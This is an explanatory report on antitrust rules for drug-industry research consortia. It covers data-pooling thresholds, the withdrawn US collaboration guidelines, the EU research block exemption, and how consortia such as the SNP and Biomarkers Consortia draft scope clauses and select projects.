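Suppose six drug companies want to know the average fee that hospitals charge for each patient in a clinical trial. A survey firm collects last year's figures and weights each company by the number of patients it enrolled. The weights are 10%, 12%, 14%, 16%, 18% and 30%. The survey has enough contributors, but it fails because the largest company's weight is above the 25% limit.

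The obvious remedy is to leave out the largest company. That leaves five contributors, which is still enough, but their weights now add up to 70 instead of 100, and the company with 18 has become too large:

$$\frac{18}{70}\approx 25.7\%$$

The survey firm could instead keep all six companies and reduce the weight of the largest. Reducing it to 25 doesn't work, because the total falls as well and 25 out of 95 is 26.3%. The highest weight $w$ that passes satisfies

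$$\frac{w}{70+w}\le \frac14,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w\le \frac{70}{3}\approx 23.3$$

A weight of 23 is therefore safe.

| Company | Share with all six | Share without F | Share with F capped at 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 14.3% | 10.8% |
| B | 12% | 17.1% | 12.9% |
| C | 14% | 20.0% | 15.1% |
| D | 16% | 22.9% | 17.2% |
| E | 18% | 25.7% | 19.4% |
| F | 30% | – | 24.7% |
| Result | Fails | Fails | Passes |

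The cap makes the reported average slightly wrong. If F pays $20,000 per patient and the others pay $10,000 on average, the true average is $13,000, while the capped average is about $12,500. The survey firm should tell readers that it used a cap.

It should also avoid publishing the average both with and without F. Anyone who knew the original weights could then subtract one from the other and recover F's fee exactly:

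$$\frac{100\times 13{,}000-70\times 10{,}000}{30}=20{,}000$$

Statement 6 was about prices and costs, so it is at best a rough guide for scientific data. Prices in some markets are out of date after three months, but a decision to abandon a drug is still informative to rivals after that time. The number of contributors can also mislead. If ten companies pool toxicity results but only one of them works on a certain class of molecule, every figure for that class comes from that company. The person combining the data therefore has to apply the test to each line of the published table.

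### Withdrawal, and the search for a replacement

None of these numbers is in force now. The Justice Department withdrew its older policy statements on 3 February 2023, according to the law firm Cadwalader, and the FTC withdrew the health care statements that July. The two agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines on 11 December 2024. The FTC's commissioners split 3–2 on that decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). The agencies said the guidelines did not account for technologies such as artificial intelligence and pricing algorithms, and advised companies to read the statutes and case law instead.

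Bedoya (2024), writing for the majority in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, defended the decision to withdraw the guidelines. He argued that they ignored more than two decades of court rulings, relied on policy documents that the agencies had since withdrawn, and offered safe harbours with "no basis in federal antitrust law", and that companies might therefore rely on them by mistake. Melissa Holyoak, one of the two dissenters, objected that withdrawing the guidelines without a replacement left businesses "grasping in the dark".

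Bedoya was right that Congress never enacted a 20% threshold, but the safety zones did not guarantee immunity. A U.S. Department of Justice paper explains that the agencies could still challenge conduct inside a zone, though they would do so only in extraordinary circumstances. Companies used the zones to predict what enforcers would do, and court decisions are less useful for that. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's July 2026 collection said the case law on information sharing was less clear than the agencies had implied and had since become "murkier".

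The other dissenter, Andrew Ferguson, later became the FTC's chairman. In February 2026 the agencies opened a public consultation on new guidance. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment* quotes Ferguson as saying that the previous administration had acted "out of spite and resentment". The agencies asked which topics, such as joint licensing and data sharing, needed guidance, and which legal or technological changes they should consider. They later extended the deadline from 24 April to 21 May (U.S. Department of Justice, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance*, 2026).

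Commenters disagree about how precise the new guidance should be. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations*, asks for the 20% zone back and for a new 25% zone for research and development. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) cites Holyoak's and Ferguson's complaints about the withdrawal. The American Antitrust Institute, a nonprofit that favours active enforcement, is more cautious in its *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026). It wants any new text to keep the main themes of the old one but reflect what courts and economists have learned since.

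The Chamber, which represents business, put the same question to a panel of former senior enforcers. Several wanted the safety zones restored, and one argued for bringing back Statement 6 in particular. Another thought the agencies should explain their standards for information sharing but need not set a minimum number of contributors or a fixed age for data.

The argument over percentages has limited relevance to drug consortia, because a group that includes most of the large companies would often exceed 25% as well as 20%. Such a group would gain more from advice on the safeguards that the agencies expect and on technical information, which neither the old zones nor Statement 6 covered in detail. According to PYMNTS's *DOJ and FTC Consider New Framework for Competitor Partnerships* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, commenters asked how far anonymous data, combined data and restricted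 access would reduce the agencies' concerns.

In June PYMNTS reported that the agencies had announced no timetable. They have yet to issue a replacement, and the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November discussion were still asking for guidance. In the same month that it opened the consultation, the Justice Department made a filing in the frozen potato case that offers little reassurance to companies that rely on old or combined data.

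A cautious lawyer can still use the five-contributor rule as a minimum, because a survey that fails it will be hard to defend. But passing it no longer gives a company much assurance. The NCRPA still applies because agencies can't repeal an Act of Congress, so an NCRPA filing, which costs little, is more valuable now than it was when the guidelines were in force.

### The EU's exemption for joint research

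In the European Union, companies have to decide for themselves whether an agreement that restricts competition meets the conditions for exemption under Article 101. If they get it wrong, the agreement is void and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission, which enforces the rules alongside national authorities, has reduced this uncertainty by issuing block exemptions, regulations that exempt a whole class of agreements in advance.

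The current block exemption for research and development, Regulation 2023/1066, took effect on 1 July 2023 and expires on 30 June 2035. An agreement that meets its conditions is automatically exempt unless the Commission or a national authority withdraws the benefit in that case. This is a much firmer assurance than the American safety zones gave, because courts across the Union must apply the regulation and officials can't cancel it just by issuing a statement.

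If the members already compete in products that the research might improve or replace, the regulation requires their combined market share to be no more than 25% when they sign. Suppose two companies with 14% and 9% of the market for asthma drugs agree to look for a better one. Their combined share is 23%, so the exemption covers them for as long as the research lasts. If they also exploit the results jointly, it continues for seven years from the day they first sell the new drug in the EU, and after that for as long as their share stays at or below 25%. If the second company had 12% instead of 9%, their combined share of 26% would be over the limit and they would have to defend the agreement on its own merits.

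Members that don't compete in this sense face no initial limit on their market share, which may help a consortium that works on tools. If ten large drug companies develop a blood test for liver damage, it might replace other tests, but drug companies may sell few of those. The companies could plausibly qualify even though they dominate the market for drugs. The withdrawn American safety zone was less generous because its share limit applied in every market where the collaboration might affect competition.

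The agreement must also give all parties full access to the final results, for both further research and commercial use, as soon as the results are available. Universities and contract research firms can agree to use the results only for research, which suits the usual membership of a drug consortium. Parties may have to pay for access, but the price can't be so high that it blocks access. A consortium that gave its founders the full data and other parties only a summary would risk losing the exemption.

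Under EU law, fixing the price of products sold to outside customers generally disqualifies the whole agreement. A ban on members doing research in unrelated fields, or in the same field after the project has ended, also disqualifies it. While the project is running, members can agree not to do competing research if they meet the other conditions. In the US, the NCRPA protects such a promise only where it is needed to prevent misuse of confidential information or results. A consortium with members on both continents should normally follow the stricter American rule.

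In 2023 the Commission also revised its guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which include a chapter on exchanging information. A lawyer would first ask whether the information is commercially sensitive, meaning that it could reduce a company's uncertainty about what its rivals will do. Some exchanges, such as telling a competitor about future prices, can be illegal because of their object, and then the Commission doesn't have to prove any effect. For other exchanges it looks at the likely effect, which depends on how concentrated the market is, how detailed and recent the data are, and how often the companies exchange them.

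The guidelines don't set a fixed age at which data become harmless, but they do recommend precautions. A company can use a "clean team", a small group who take no part in its commercial operations and are bound to keep the information confidential, or it can give the data to an independent trustee. If companies need to exchange information to carry out an exempt research agreement, the exemption can cover that exchange, but not anything else the members tell one another when they meet.

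### Asking an authority first

A consortium whose plan doesn't clearly fit any of these rules can ask the authorities about it before starting. In the United States, it can request a business review letter from the Justice Department or an advisory opinion from the FTC. For a business review, the companies describe the proposed conduct in writing and supply any documents the department needs. The department then states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, and normally publishes both the request and its answer. The department can still challenge the plan later, and the letter doesn't stop private parties from suing. The letter also covers only the conduct the companies described.

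In 2010, the FTC's staff answered one such request from Rx-360, a consortium of drug makers and suppliers. Rx-360 wanted its members to share audits of the factories that supply their ingredients instead of each inspecting the same factory. The staff did not recommend challenging the plan.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that antitrust law would allow some collaborations needed to protect public health, including efforts to increase production of critical supplies. They also promised to answer urgent requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. In April 2020 the department cleared five medical distributors to work together on supplies of protective equipment.

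In July 2020 the US Department of Justice answered six companies interested in antibody treatments for COVID-19: Eli Lilly, AbCellera, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech and GlaxoSmithKline. Nobody knew which antibodies would work, and waiting for approval before finding factories would have delayed production by months. The companies wanted to share information about their manufacturing facilities, capacity and raw material supplies so that whichever treatments succeeded could go into large-scale production quickly.

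Capacity is normally among the most sensitive subjects rivals can discuss, because companies that know one another's limits can hold back output and raise prices. These companies wanted the information so they could produce more. They agreed to keep prices out of the exchange, and the department said it did not intend to challenge the plan. The letter is therefore useful to other consortia mainly as a model for a request. The companies named the kinds of information they wanted to exchange, explained why they needed it, and said what they would leave out.

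The European Commission gave similar assurances in "comfort letters". In April 2020 it sent one to Medicines for Europe, the trade association for generic drug makers, whose members wanted to coordinate production to prevent shortages of critical hospital medicines. Outside emergencies the Commission offers informal guidance only on novel or unresolved questions, so most consortia in Europe have to rely on their own lawyers.

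## Writing the scope clause

The value of an NCRPA filing or a business review letter depends on how well it describes the planned work, so the members have to agree in writing what they will do together. That description is the scope clause, though it is often more than one clause. The purpose, permitted work, excluded information, rights in the results, end date and membership rules may appear across a contract, a project plan and a separate antitrust policy.

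### Purpose and permitted work

The purpose should describe a job that the members can finish. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's 1999 notice of the SNP Consortium, the venture would map single-letter differences in human DNA (SNPs) and make the map freely available "on a nondiscriminatory basis". In a summary for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that July, the SNP Consortium (1999) said it would find at least 300,000 SNPs within two years and locate at least 150,000 of them on the genome. If a member had proposed testing whether a SNP predicted who responded to its own asthma drug, anyone who had read the purpose could have told the member that the work was out of scope.

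NIH's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the IQ Consortium, signed in 2015, is much vaguer. It concerns tissue chips, small devices in which living human cells imitate an organ. Its one-sentence "Scope" section commits the parties to efforts that will "help refine microphysiological technology", which could include testing a member's newest compound on a chip. The memorandum transfers no money and leaves any collaboration between a company and an NIH-funded researcher to a separate agreement, so the vagueness may do little damage. But it doesn't limit what the companies tell one another, and any such limits would have to come from the IQ Consortium's own rules.

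A list of permitted work narrows the purpose further. *Features of Procompetitive Collaborations in the Life Sciences* (Finch and Geirhofer, 2021), whose first author had been a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, describes several ways to do this. Companies can work together on discovery and compete once there is something to sell, share a technology for finding drugs but not the drugs they find with it, or confine the work to one disease. The paper compares this with a mobile phone standard, which has to specify the signals between phones and base stations for the system to work but leaves each manufacturer to design its own screen and camera.

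Contreras and Vertinsky similarly advise limiting joint work to a shared obstacle that is too difficult, risky or expensive for one firm to overcome, and keeping it away from specific products and areas where members actively compete. They would also require members to spell out the scientific and economic benefits they expect. A group that can't say why its members need one another for a task should probably leave the task out.

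### Three things to keep out

Consortia commonly need to exclude compound-specific data, prices and costs, and pipeline plans. Each exclusion has a different main purpose, and a scientist could break any of them without noticing.

The ban on compound-specific data mostly protects property, such as unpatented structures, but it also keeps rivals from learning that a drug is behind schedule. The ban has become more important as companies have become more willing to share genetic data. Fishburn's *AMPlifying targets* quotes David Wholley of the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health as saying that the competitive line had moved to "the therapy and the compound".

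Removing names and structures from the data isn't enough, though. Suppose a certain protein in the blood rises only when a drug blocks one particular receptor. If a company contributes anonymous samples to a biomarker study and all of them have high levels of that protein, every other member will know the target of the company's drug. The exclusion therefore has to cover anything that would let a member identify the compound or its target.

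Companies also disagree about which compounds are most sensitive. *Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology* describes this disagreement in eTOX, a European project in which drug companies pooled their old toxicology reports. Some participants worried most about data on marketed drugs, others about drugs in development. Even structures from terminated projects could become valuable again if someone found a new use for them. Most companies needed internal permission for each structure or report. A clause that treats all abandoned compounds as nonsensitive would suit some members and alarm others, so it's safer to let each compound's owner decide.

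Scope clauses exclude prices and costs to protect competition. A company may not care whether a rival learns what it pays a hospital for each trial patient, but companies that all know one another's rates can more easily hold those rates down together. Finch and Geirhofer say that collaborators should never exchange price or cost information, market shares or commercial terms. Taken literally, this would stop a consortium from discussing its own budget, but the US statute makes an exception for what a venture reasonably requires. Members can avoid many harder cases by using units other than money. For example, a team that wants to show that a biomarker would make trials cheaper can calculate how many fewer patients a trial would need, and each company can work out the saving privately.

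The ban on sharing pipeline plans protects both secrets and competition. It is hard to apply because joint work needs a schedule, and a member's preferred schedule may give away its plans. Some services can't work without such information. One is conect4children, a European network for clinical trials in children. Companies have to give it confidential details of a trial so that it can help them choose hospitals and judge whether the trial is feasible. According to *The route to financial sustainability of a large Public Private Partnership*, each company discloses these details under its own agreement with the network, and the network assessed its own performance using only anonymised data that the companies had volunteered. The ban still holds between the companies, because the details go to the network and not to the other members.

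Technical information outside these three categories is less dangerous, but Finch and Geirhofer would still restrict it to people who need it for the project. Contreras and Vertinsky add that a consortium may have to keep staff out of the shared research if they work on a company's own competing programme. This is a drawback because those staff may know the subject best.

### What the SNP Consortium did with its results

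The SNP Consortium is the best-known example of an agreement that relied on its rules for ownership and publication. Describing how it began, Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust reported in *New Paradigms in Industry* (2003) that Glaxo had estimated a first map with 150,000 SNPs would cost about $250 million, and every large company would have needed one.

Ten companies promised the SNP Consortium $3 million each and the Wellcome Trust promised $14 million, for a total of $44 million (often rounded up to $45 million). The consortium budgeted $31.5 million of this for finding SNPs and divided that work equally among the Whitehead Institute, Washington University and the Sanger Centre. Stanford did the laboratory mapping and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory ran the database. The contracts set quarterly targets and let the consortium end the work or move it elsewhere if a centre missed them. Each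 paying member had a seat on the board, but the chairman and chief executive, Arthur Holden, came from outside the member companies and was the consortium's only employee.

The $250 million comparison is slightly too favorable to the consortium. The consortium planned to locate about three quarters of its mapped SNPs by computer, using the publicly funded sequence that the Human Genome Project was publishing. A company working alone could also have used much of that sequence.

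The consortium released the map to everyone in batches, and neither its members nor the sequencing centres had advance access to the SNPs. Morgan says that public release was attractive partly because a "cabal of companies" that shares results only among its members can run into antitrust trouble, particularly in the United States.

The ten companies had a large share of the world drug market. If they alone had owned the map, a smaller competitor would have had to pay for another one or develop drugs without it, and the large companies would have gained that lead by joining forces. Because everyone got the map on the same day, members could gain an advantage only through their own use of it.

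Equal access couldn't stop members from discussing other things when they met, so in 1999 the consortium also adopted compliance guidelines. Contreras and Vertinsky report that these banned members from exchanging competitive information in connection with any of the consortium's activities, and from using it as a cover for collusion. Other consortia can't borrow the wording because the guidelines are unpublished, though the *North Carolina Law Review* has a copy on file.

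The companies also worried that someone might download the published data, patent it and sell it back to them. Morgan recalls that executives did not want to explain that to their boards. A task force of lawyers from the companies and the Wellcome Trust took a long time to find a solution.

The SNP Consortium feared that releasing SNPs before anyone knew where they were on the genome could help others get patents, even though immediate publication was the obvious choice because nobody can patent what is already public. Eisenberg (2000), in *Genomics in the public domain*, explains how early publication can backfire in a similar way. Suppose a university and a company have each sequenced a different part of a gene. If the university posts its part, the company can use it to complete the gene and apply for a patent that it couldn't have sought before.

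It therefore filed patent applications on its SNPs in bundles to secure filing dates, with no intention of obtaining a patent. US law at the time let an applicant give up the right to a patent and turn the application into a "statutory invention registration", which the patent office would publish. The registration then blocked other people's claims as of the original filing date, even though outsiders could not read it until later.

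The consortium might file a patent application on a SNP in August and release the SNP in November. A firm that discovered the same SNP in September and applied for a patent would fail, even though it could not have known about the August filing. In 1999 Congress changed the law so that the patent office published applications after 18 months. The consortium could then get much the same effect by letting an application be published and abandoning it. Its contracts also barred the academic laboratories from patenting what they found.

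Eisenberg points out that during those months of secrecy, researchers who needed SNPs urgently could get them only from private collections, and the consortium's commercial rivals couldn't tell which SNPs were still worth patenting. Since the delay was only about three months, it was probably justified to keep the map free.

Other projects have chosen different rules. KEI (2025), a nonprofit that works on intellectual property policy, describes how the International HapMap Project, which began in 2002, at first gave access only to registered users who accepted limits on filing patents. The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium let companies patent the safety tests they developed together but required them to give other members access, according to the Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners*. That requirement protects members from one another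 but doesn't cover outsiders, who need a separate promise.

### The Biomarkers Consortium's rules, clause by clause

The SNP Consortium had one project and could write one set of terms. The Biomarkers Consortium runs many projects, so lawyers for NIH, the FDA, two industry associations and the foundation that manages the consortium negotiated its general policies in advance. Each project then added its own terms, as Wholley (2010) explains in *Precompetitive Collaboration in Biomedicine*. Europe's Innovative Health Initiative, the successor to the Innovative Medicines Initiative, also has two layers of terms. *The Innovative Health Initiative public–private partnership* describes a grant agreement with common provisions and a consortium agreement that the members of each project sign among themselves.

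The Biomarkers Consortium's public *General Intellectual Property and Data Sharing Principles* define "data" as scientific or technical information, excluding "financial, administrative, cost and pricing, or management information". A promise to share data therefore never obliges a company to reveal its costs. The consortium's separate antitrust policy covers whether it may do so. The principles also require a roster for each project team, so that everyone knows who is entitled to the team's data and licences.

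The next part covers the project plan, which must state the objectives, the start and end milestones, and the existing data the team will need. That data should be "limited and sufficient to achieve the goals of the project", so a company can refuse a request for its full trial records if the project needs only two blood measurements.

Members must also disclose relevant patents and patent applications by the time they submit the plan. Without this rule, a company could steer the team towards a blood test on which it had quietly applied for a patent, then charge everyone else to use the test once regulators had accepted it. The team must put its rules on ownership and licensing into a binding agreement, which the foundation's lawyers check for antitrust problems before anyone accepts it.

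If several companies contribute existing data, the team consults antitrust counsel and combines the data as far as the antitrust guidelines require. It then analyses the combined data, which should not show which company supplied what. The team must state in the plan which results it will publish, when and how.

Companies keep ownership of whatever they bring and give the rest of the team a free licence to use it, but only for research within the project. A member can analyse the shared data using its own methods if it reports the methods and results to the team within an agreed time. This rule prevents a company from taking everyone's data and keeping the best finding to itself.

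New inventions belong to the inventor's employer, who can patent them. The employer must give every team member a free licence and offer everyone else a research licence, which the principles don't generally require to be free unless the invention came from federally funded work. Members may challenge one another's patents. A company that wants to abandon a patent on a joint invention must first give the consortium a chance to find someone to take it over.

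These rules are more flexible than the SNP Consortium's and give outsiders less access. Broad availability is one of the stated goals, but each team decides what to release and can protect members' pooled confidential data. The principles also contain no outright ban on sharing compound-specific data or pipeline plans. They rely on the project plan to exclude unnecessary information and on lawyers to catch any that is shared anyway.

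This flexibility allowed the consortium to run I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial that tested experimental drugs from several companies. A ban on compound-specific data would have made no sense in such a trial. Wholley (2011) sets out the terms in *Facilitating Collaborations to Develop Combination Investigational Cancer Therapies*. Each company kept its existing rights to its drug. The foundation held the rights to new inventions and returned the income, less its costs, to the inventors. If the trial produced a biomarker that predicted who would benefit from one company's drug, that company could negotiate for exclusive rights to use the biomarker with its own drug, but "not across class", so it couldn't stop a rival from using the same biomarker with a similar drug.

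### How long it lasts and who can join or leave

Contreras and Vertinsky recommend an end date based on how long the work should reasonably take, and warn that an agreement lasting ten years or more might be treated as a merger. Most of the consortia whose websites they reviewed had organised their work into projects or phases of no more than five years. This is common practice rather than a legal limit, but a group that wants a longer term should be able to explain why. A short term also lets the members and the authorities see how the collaboration affects competition before it has done much harm.

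An event can serve as the end date. When the Justice Department cleared the six makers of COVID-19 antibodies in 2020, it gave weight to their promise to stop when the crisis ended, according to Finch and Geirhofer. NIH's memorandum with the IQ Consortium, by contrast, lasts for "the entire duration of the PROJECT term" and gives no date.

During the collaboration, each member should keep making its own decisions about products. Contreras and Vertinsky call this critical and would allow limits only on how members use the pooled resources. The antibody makers followed this principle, each deciding for itself how much manufacturing capacity to devote to COVID-19.

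Membership should normally be open to any company with relevant expertise and an interest in the work, particularly in drug research, where latecomers struggle to catch up. If a consortium has a good reason to stay small, publishing its results quickly and without restrictions can make up for some of the harm of excluding others.

Leaving should be easy too, so that a company can pursue its own project when it no longer wants to share. But according to the SNP Consortium's 1999 slides, its members could not withdraw except for "under performance". The budget depended on every company paying for both years. The rule was tolerable because the commitment was short and members could do whatever research they liked in the meantime. The same rule would be hard to defend in a ten-year consortium that restricted outside research.

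### A clause for an invented liver project

Suppose six drug companies want to know whether three blood proteins can reveal drug-induced liver injury earlier than the usual tests do. They have samples stored from their own trials, and they hire an independent data manager. A short scope clause might read as follows.

1. **Purpose.** The members will test whether proteins A, B and C detect liver injury from drugs earlier than standard blood tests, and will publish the answer.
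2. **Permitted work.** Members may pay for tests on stored samples. They will send the samples and the patients' liver results only to the data manager.
3. **Exclusions.** No member may give another (a) information that would let it identify an unpublished compound or that compound's target; (b) prices, costs or commercial terms, apart from the project's own budget; or (c) non-public plans to start, delay, stop or launch a product.
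4. **Results.** The data manager will release the combined results to members and the public on the same day. Members keep their samples and compounds, and will not patent the use of A, B or C to detect liver injury.
5. **Independence.** Each member makes its own product decisions and may do its own liver research.
6. **Term and membership.** The project ends after three years, or on publication if that is sooner. Any organisation that contributes suitable samples or an equal share of the cost may join. A member may leave on 60 days' notice, but paragraph 3 still binds it.

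In the first month, a scientist asks the group to add protein D, which rose sharply in one of their company's trials. The purpose names three proteins, so the members would have to amend it. If D rises only with drugs that block a particular receptor, the scientist also can't show the group the trial data, because paragraph 3(a) covers the target. The company could propose D based on published research. But if few people would think of D without having such a drug, even the proposal would reveal the target, and no wording can prevent that. The company has to decide whether what it could learn about D is worth revealing the target.

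Later, another member notices that the test seems to miss injuries from one chemical class and asks for separate results for that class. The request makes scientific sense, but only two companies supplied samples from such drugs, so each could subtract its own results from the total and learn the other's exactly. With three contributors, a member could work out only the combined figure for the other two. The draft doesn't deal with this, so the members should add a sentence to paragraph 4: "The data manager will not report results for any group of compounds to which fewer than three members contributed, unless the owners agree."

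A third company asks for the results three months early because it is about to design a phase 3 trial. Giving the reason would breach paragraph 3(c), and private early access would breach paragraph 4. The company can ask the data manager, without explaining why, whether the whole project could go faster so that everyone gets the results sooner.

The answer should be different if the company is worried about patient safety. Suppose protein B is very high in samples from a trial that is still running. The draft would make the company wait for the combined results, which could be dangerous, so the draft needs another sentence: "The data manager will give each member the results from its own samples at once, and nothing in this agreement delays a safety report to a regulator."

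## Deciding which projects fall inside the boundary

Committees of consortium members usually judge whether each new proposal fits the scope clause, so companies help decide whether a project would affect their own business. The Biomarkers Consortium's process is the easiest to follow because the consortium has published its criteria and its leaders have described each step.

### From concept form to launch

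Anyone can propose a project to the Biomarkers Consortium. An NIH page, *Partnership Examples*, mentions members, academics, patient advocates and the public. The proposer asks the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), which manages the consortium, for a concept form. The completed form goes to one of four steering committees, which cover cancer, neuroscience, metabolic disorders, and inflammation and immunity. According to FNIH, they judge a concept on:

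- suitability to the consortium's goals
- scientific importance
- clinical relevance
- regulatory impact
- feasibility, and the potential to attract funding from several kinds of organisation.

The published criteria don't include whether a project is precompetitive. That test appeared on a chart Wholley presented in 2010, next to scientific merit and feasibility. A committee could still apply it under the first criterion, but a proposer couldn't tell from the published list what would fail.

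*The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health Biomarkers Consortium* (Menetski, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2019) describes the next steps. If the steering committee likes the concept, a working group writes a detailed plan with a budget, a proposed team and an estimate of the chances of success. The consortium's *Biomarkers Consortium General Intellectual Property and Data Sharing Principles* (2020) also require the plan to identify obstacles, such as missing licences or limits on what patients agreed to. The steering committee comments on the plan, and the executive committee decides whether to approve it. FNIH starts raising money only after approval, and the project launches once everything it needs is in hand or under contract.

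The consortium's project on osteoarthritis of the knee took about five years to win approval. No approved drug slows the joint damage in osteoarthritis, and companies have struggled to develop one partly because they lack good ways to measure the damage. X-rays can show the space in the joint narrowing, but the narrowing often doesn't match a patient's symptoms. After the FDA published a notice about the problem in 2007, a medical society brought together experts from universities and companies, who finished a consensus document in 2009. Two academics, David Hunter of the University of Sydney and Virginia Byers Kraus of Duke University, then led work on a project plan based on it, which the executive committee approved in 2012. Drug and biotechnology companies helped pay for the project, and diagnostics companies donated tests. Using scans and samples from 600 people, the team found 9 biochemical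 markers and 12 MRI markers that helped predict which knees would get worse.

This project was easy to place inside the boundary. It didn't test anyone's drug, and the scans and samples came from a public collection, so no company had to share its own data. In 2017 the committee approved a follow-up to check the markers against seven sets of clinical trial data. The follow-up is harder to place if the trials belong to companies, because the data could show how their drugs performed.

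Approval does not guarantee that a project will start. According to Wholley, by February 2010 the consortium had launched seven projects, at a cost of about $14 million, and approved another eight that had not started. Companies can therefore stop a project by declining to pay for it, without voting against it.

### Who sits on the committees

The executive committee has equal numbers of senior people from NIH, the FDA and the drug industry. A patient advocate and someone from the industry's main trade association also sit on it, and a member of FNIH's board leads it. The steering committees have scientists from member organisations, government and universities.

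Wholley's slides list the members of both committees in 2010. Four of the 14 executive committee members worked for drug companies, and a fifth worked for a biotechnology trade association. Two of the four were from Eli Lilly, though one of them sat as an FNIH board member rather than an industry representative. On the cancer steering committee, 21 of the 40 members worked for companies, including four from Pfizer. Seven came from the FDA or the National Cancer Institute, and most of the rest came from universities, cancer centres and charities. Companies therefore had more influence over the choice of cancer concepts than over the approval of final plans.

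The cancer committee also included Pearl Huang of Merck and two people from AstraZeneca. That same month, Huang told a workshop that the two companies' joint cancer trial was not precompetitive. All three were highly qualified to judge a cancer proposal, but they also had a large stake in the decision.

A steering committee can reject a concept, the executive committee can reject a plan, and FNIH's lawyer can hold up a project at the antitrust review. Neither Menetski and colleagues nor the consortium's principles give a voting rule, so it's unclear how many members it takes to defeat a proposal.

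A single member may have more power after a project launches. The investigators, funders, FDA representatives and FNIH staff on the project team have an equal voice, and FNIH doesn't pay for a milestone until the whole team agrees that the project has reached it. This prevents a company from pushing through weak results, but it could also let a company that dislikes the project's direction delay payment.

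### When members have rival products

Some projects include direct competitors without much difficulty. The consortium's adiponectin study used data from four drug companies on patients taking the same class of diabetes drug, according to *Biomarker qualification via public-private partnerships* (2010). The team studied the whole class, so it did not have to decide whose drug worked best.

NIMBLE, a liver disease project, did have to compare products. Diagnosing the early stages of a serious form of fatty liver disease requires a painful, expensive biopsy, according to FNIH's *Accelerating New Treatments, Delivering Impact*. The NIMBLE team therefore tried five panels of blood tests on 1,073 people. *A data-driven approach to decode metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease* reports that several markers met performance targets the team had set in advance. One commercial test,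 NIS4, scored 0.81 at identifying at-risk patients, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A company would find it hard to favour its own test once the data came in, because the targets would already be fixed and the results would be public. It could do so more easily while the team was choosing the targets and deciding which tests to include, so a company with a test under consideration should withdraw from those decisions.

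Drugs are harder to fit inside the boundary than tests. Thomas Insel, an NIH institute director who served on the executive committee, described the consortium's approach at a workshop soon after the consortium's launch. The National Academies' summary of that workshop, *Biomarker and Biosignature Principles*, defines a project as competitive if an individual company stands to gain financially, for instance because the project tests a particular drug or diagnostic. Insel acknowledged that the consortium had not yet defined the exact boundary.

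On that reading, the I-SPY 2 breast cancer trial would have fallen outside the boundary, because it was to test up to 12 experimental drugs. The executive committee approved it in 2010. Wholley's slides for that year give a much looser standard, that no single company "stands to be the sole beneficiary". The Merck and AstraZeneca trial would also have met that standard, since two companies stood to benefit.

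There were better reasons to allow I-SPY 2. Several companies could enter drugs, and FNIH itself held the FDA's permission for the trial. The consortium also expected the results to be useful beyond any one drug and promised to make them broadly available. A committee that wants to admit this sort of trial should write these conditions down, because "no sole beneficiary" alone would let in almost any joint venture.

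Insel also told the workshop that conflicts of interest mattered less in this consortium because all its work would be public, members signed extensive disclosure documents, and it had no diagnostics or device makers, which might regard new biomarkers as their property. But by 2010 Scout Diagnostics was a contributing member, and the consortium's principles now list both the diagnostics and device industries among its participants. The consortium did adopt a conflict-of-interest policy.

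### Fixing the projects before signing

The companies and agencies in the Accelerating Medicines Partnership agreed on its main projects before it began. They negotiated for more than two years, then started a five-year collaboration with three disease programmes, each with its own budget, research plan and milestones.

NIH, the FDA, companies and patient organisations all have seats on the steering committees and on the executive committee above them, according to Contreras and Vertinsky. Patient groups contributed $1.6 million of the roughly $234 million budget, less than 1%, so their seats don't depend on how much they pay. The agreements are confidential, and outsiders can't see how the committees vote.

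The long negotiation gave each company a strong veto because any company could refuse to sign. A company could also protect a promising drug target by never mentioning it. Both powers may help explain why the partnership kept to safe subjects such as biomarkers.

For members with rival products, the main safeguard is the ban on using results in their own drug programmes before publication. The ban is sensible but difficult to enforce. A company scientist who sees early data suggesting that a target is hopeless can advise colleagues to spend less on it without saying why. The company would then have used the result, and probably nobody outside would notice.

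### Letting companies set the topics

In the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a topic was in practice precompetitive if enough companies were willing to work on it together. Scientists from several companies drew up a research topic, and groups of academics then competed to work on it with them. The companies dealt with intellectual property questions before the collaboration began. In *Toward Developing a Cultural, Legal, and Behavioral Framework for Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011), the Institute of Medicine's summary of the July 2010 workshop, Martin Yuille describes this process as an operational way to define the boundary.

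Under this procedure, a company with a rival product could stay out or suggest a narrower topic without explaining why the subject was sensitive. It could decide what to share but couldn't necessarily stop the others from going ahead. The European Union paid for the academic side, so it could presumably refuse to fund a topic, though in Yuille's account it has no part in writing topics.

At the workshop, Sally John liked the way companies could identify shared bottlenecks and contribute to the work, but said some calls for proposals had been less successful than others. Aled Edwards wanted the initiative to reconsider its rule against applicants meeting with the companies to develop a plan. Yuille replied that the initiative was already changing its procedures.

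A more basic weakness is that firms' willingness to collaborate doesn't show that a project is good for competition. The three firms in Contreras and Vertinsky's lung cancer example were all willing, but their agreement would probably still have raised antitrust concerns.

### Letting scientists start their own groups

Scientists at the IQ Consortium's member companies can start projects themselves. The consortium had nearly 40 member companies and more than 90 working groups by 2020 (BioPharm International, 2020). The scientist who champions a project chairs its working group, which writes a charter with a timeline and a list of deliverables. One of ten leadership groups, organised by subject, monitors the project's progress. The board, which has representatives from every member company, reviews all activities once a year.

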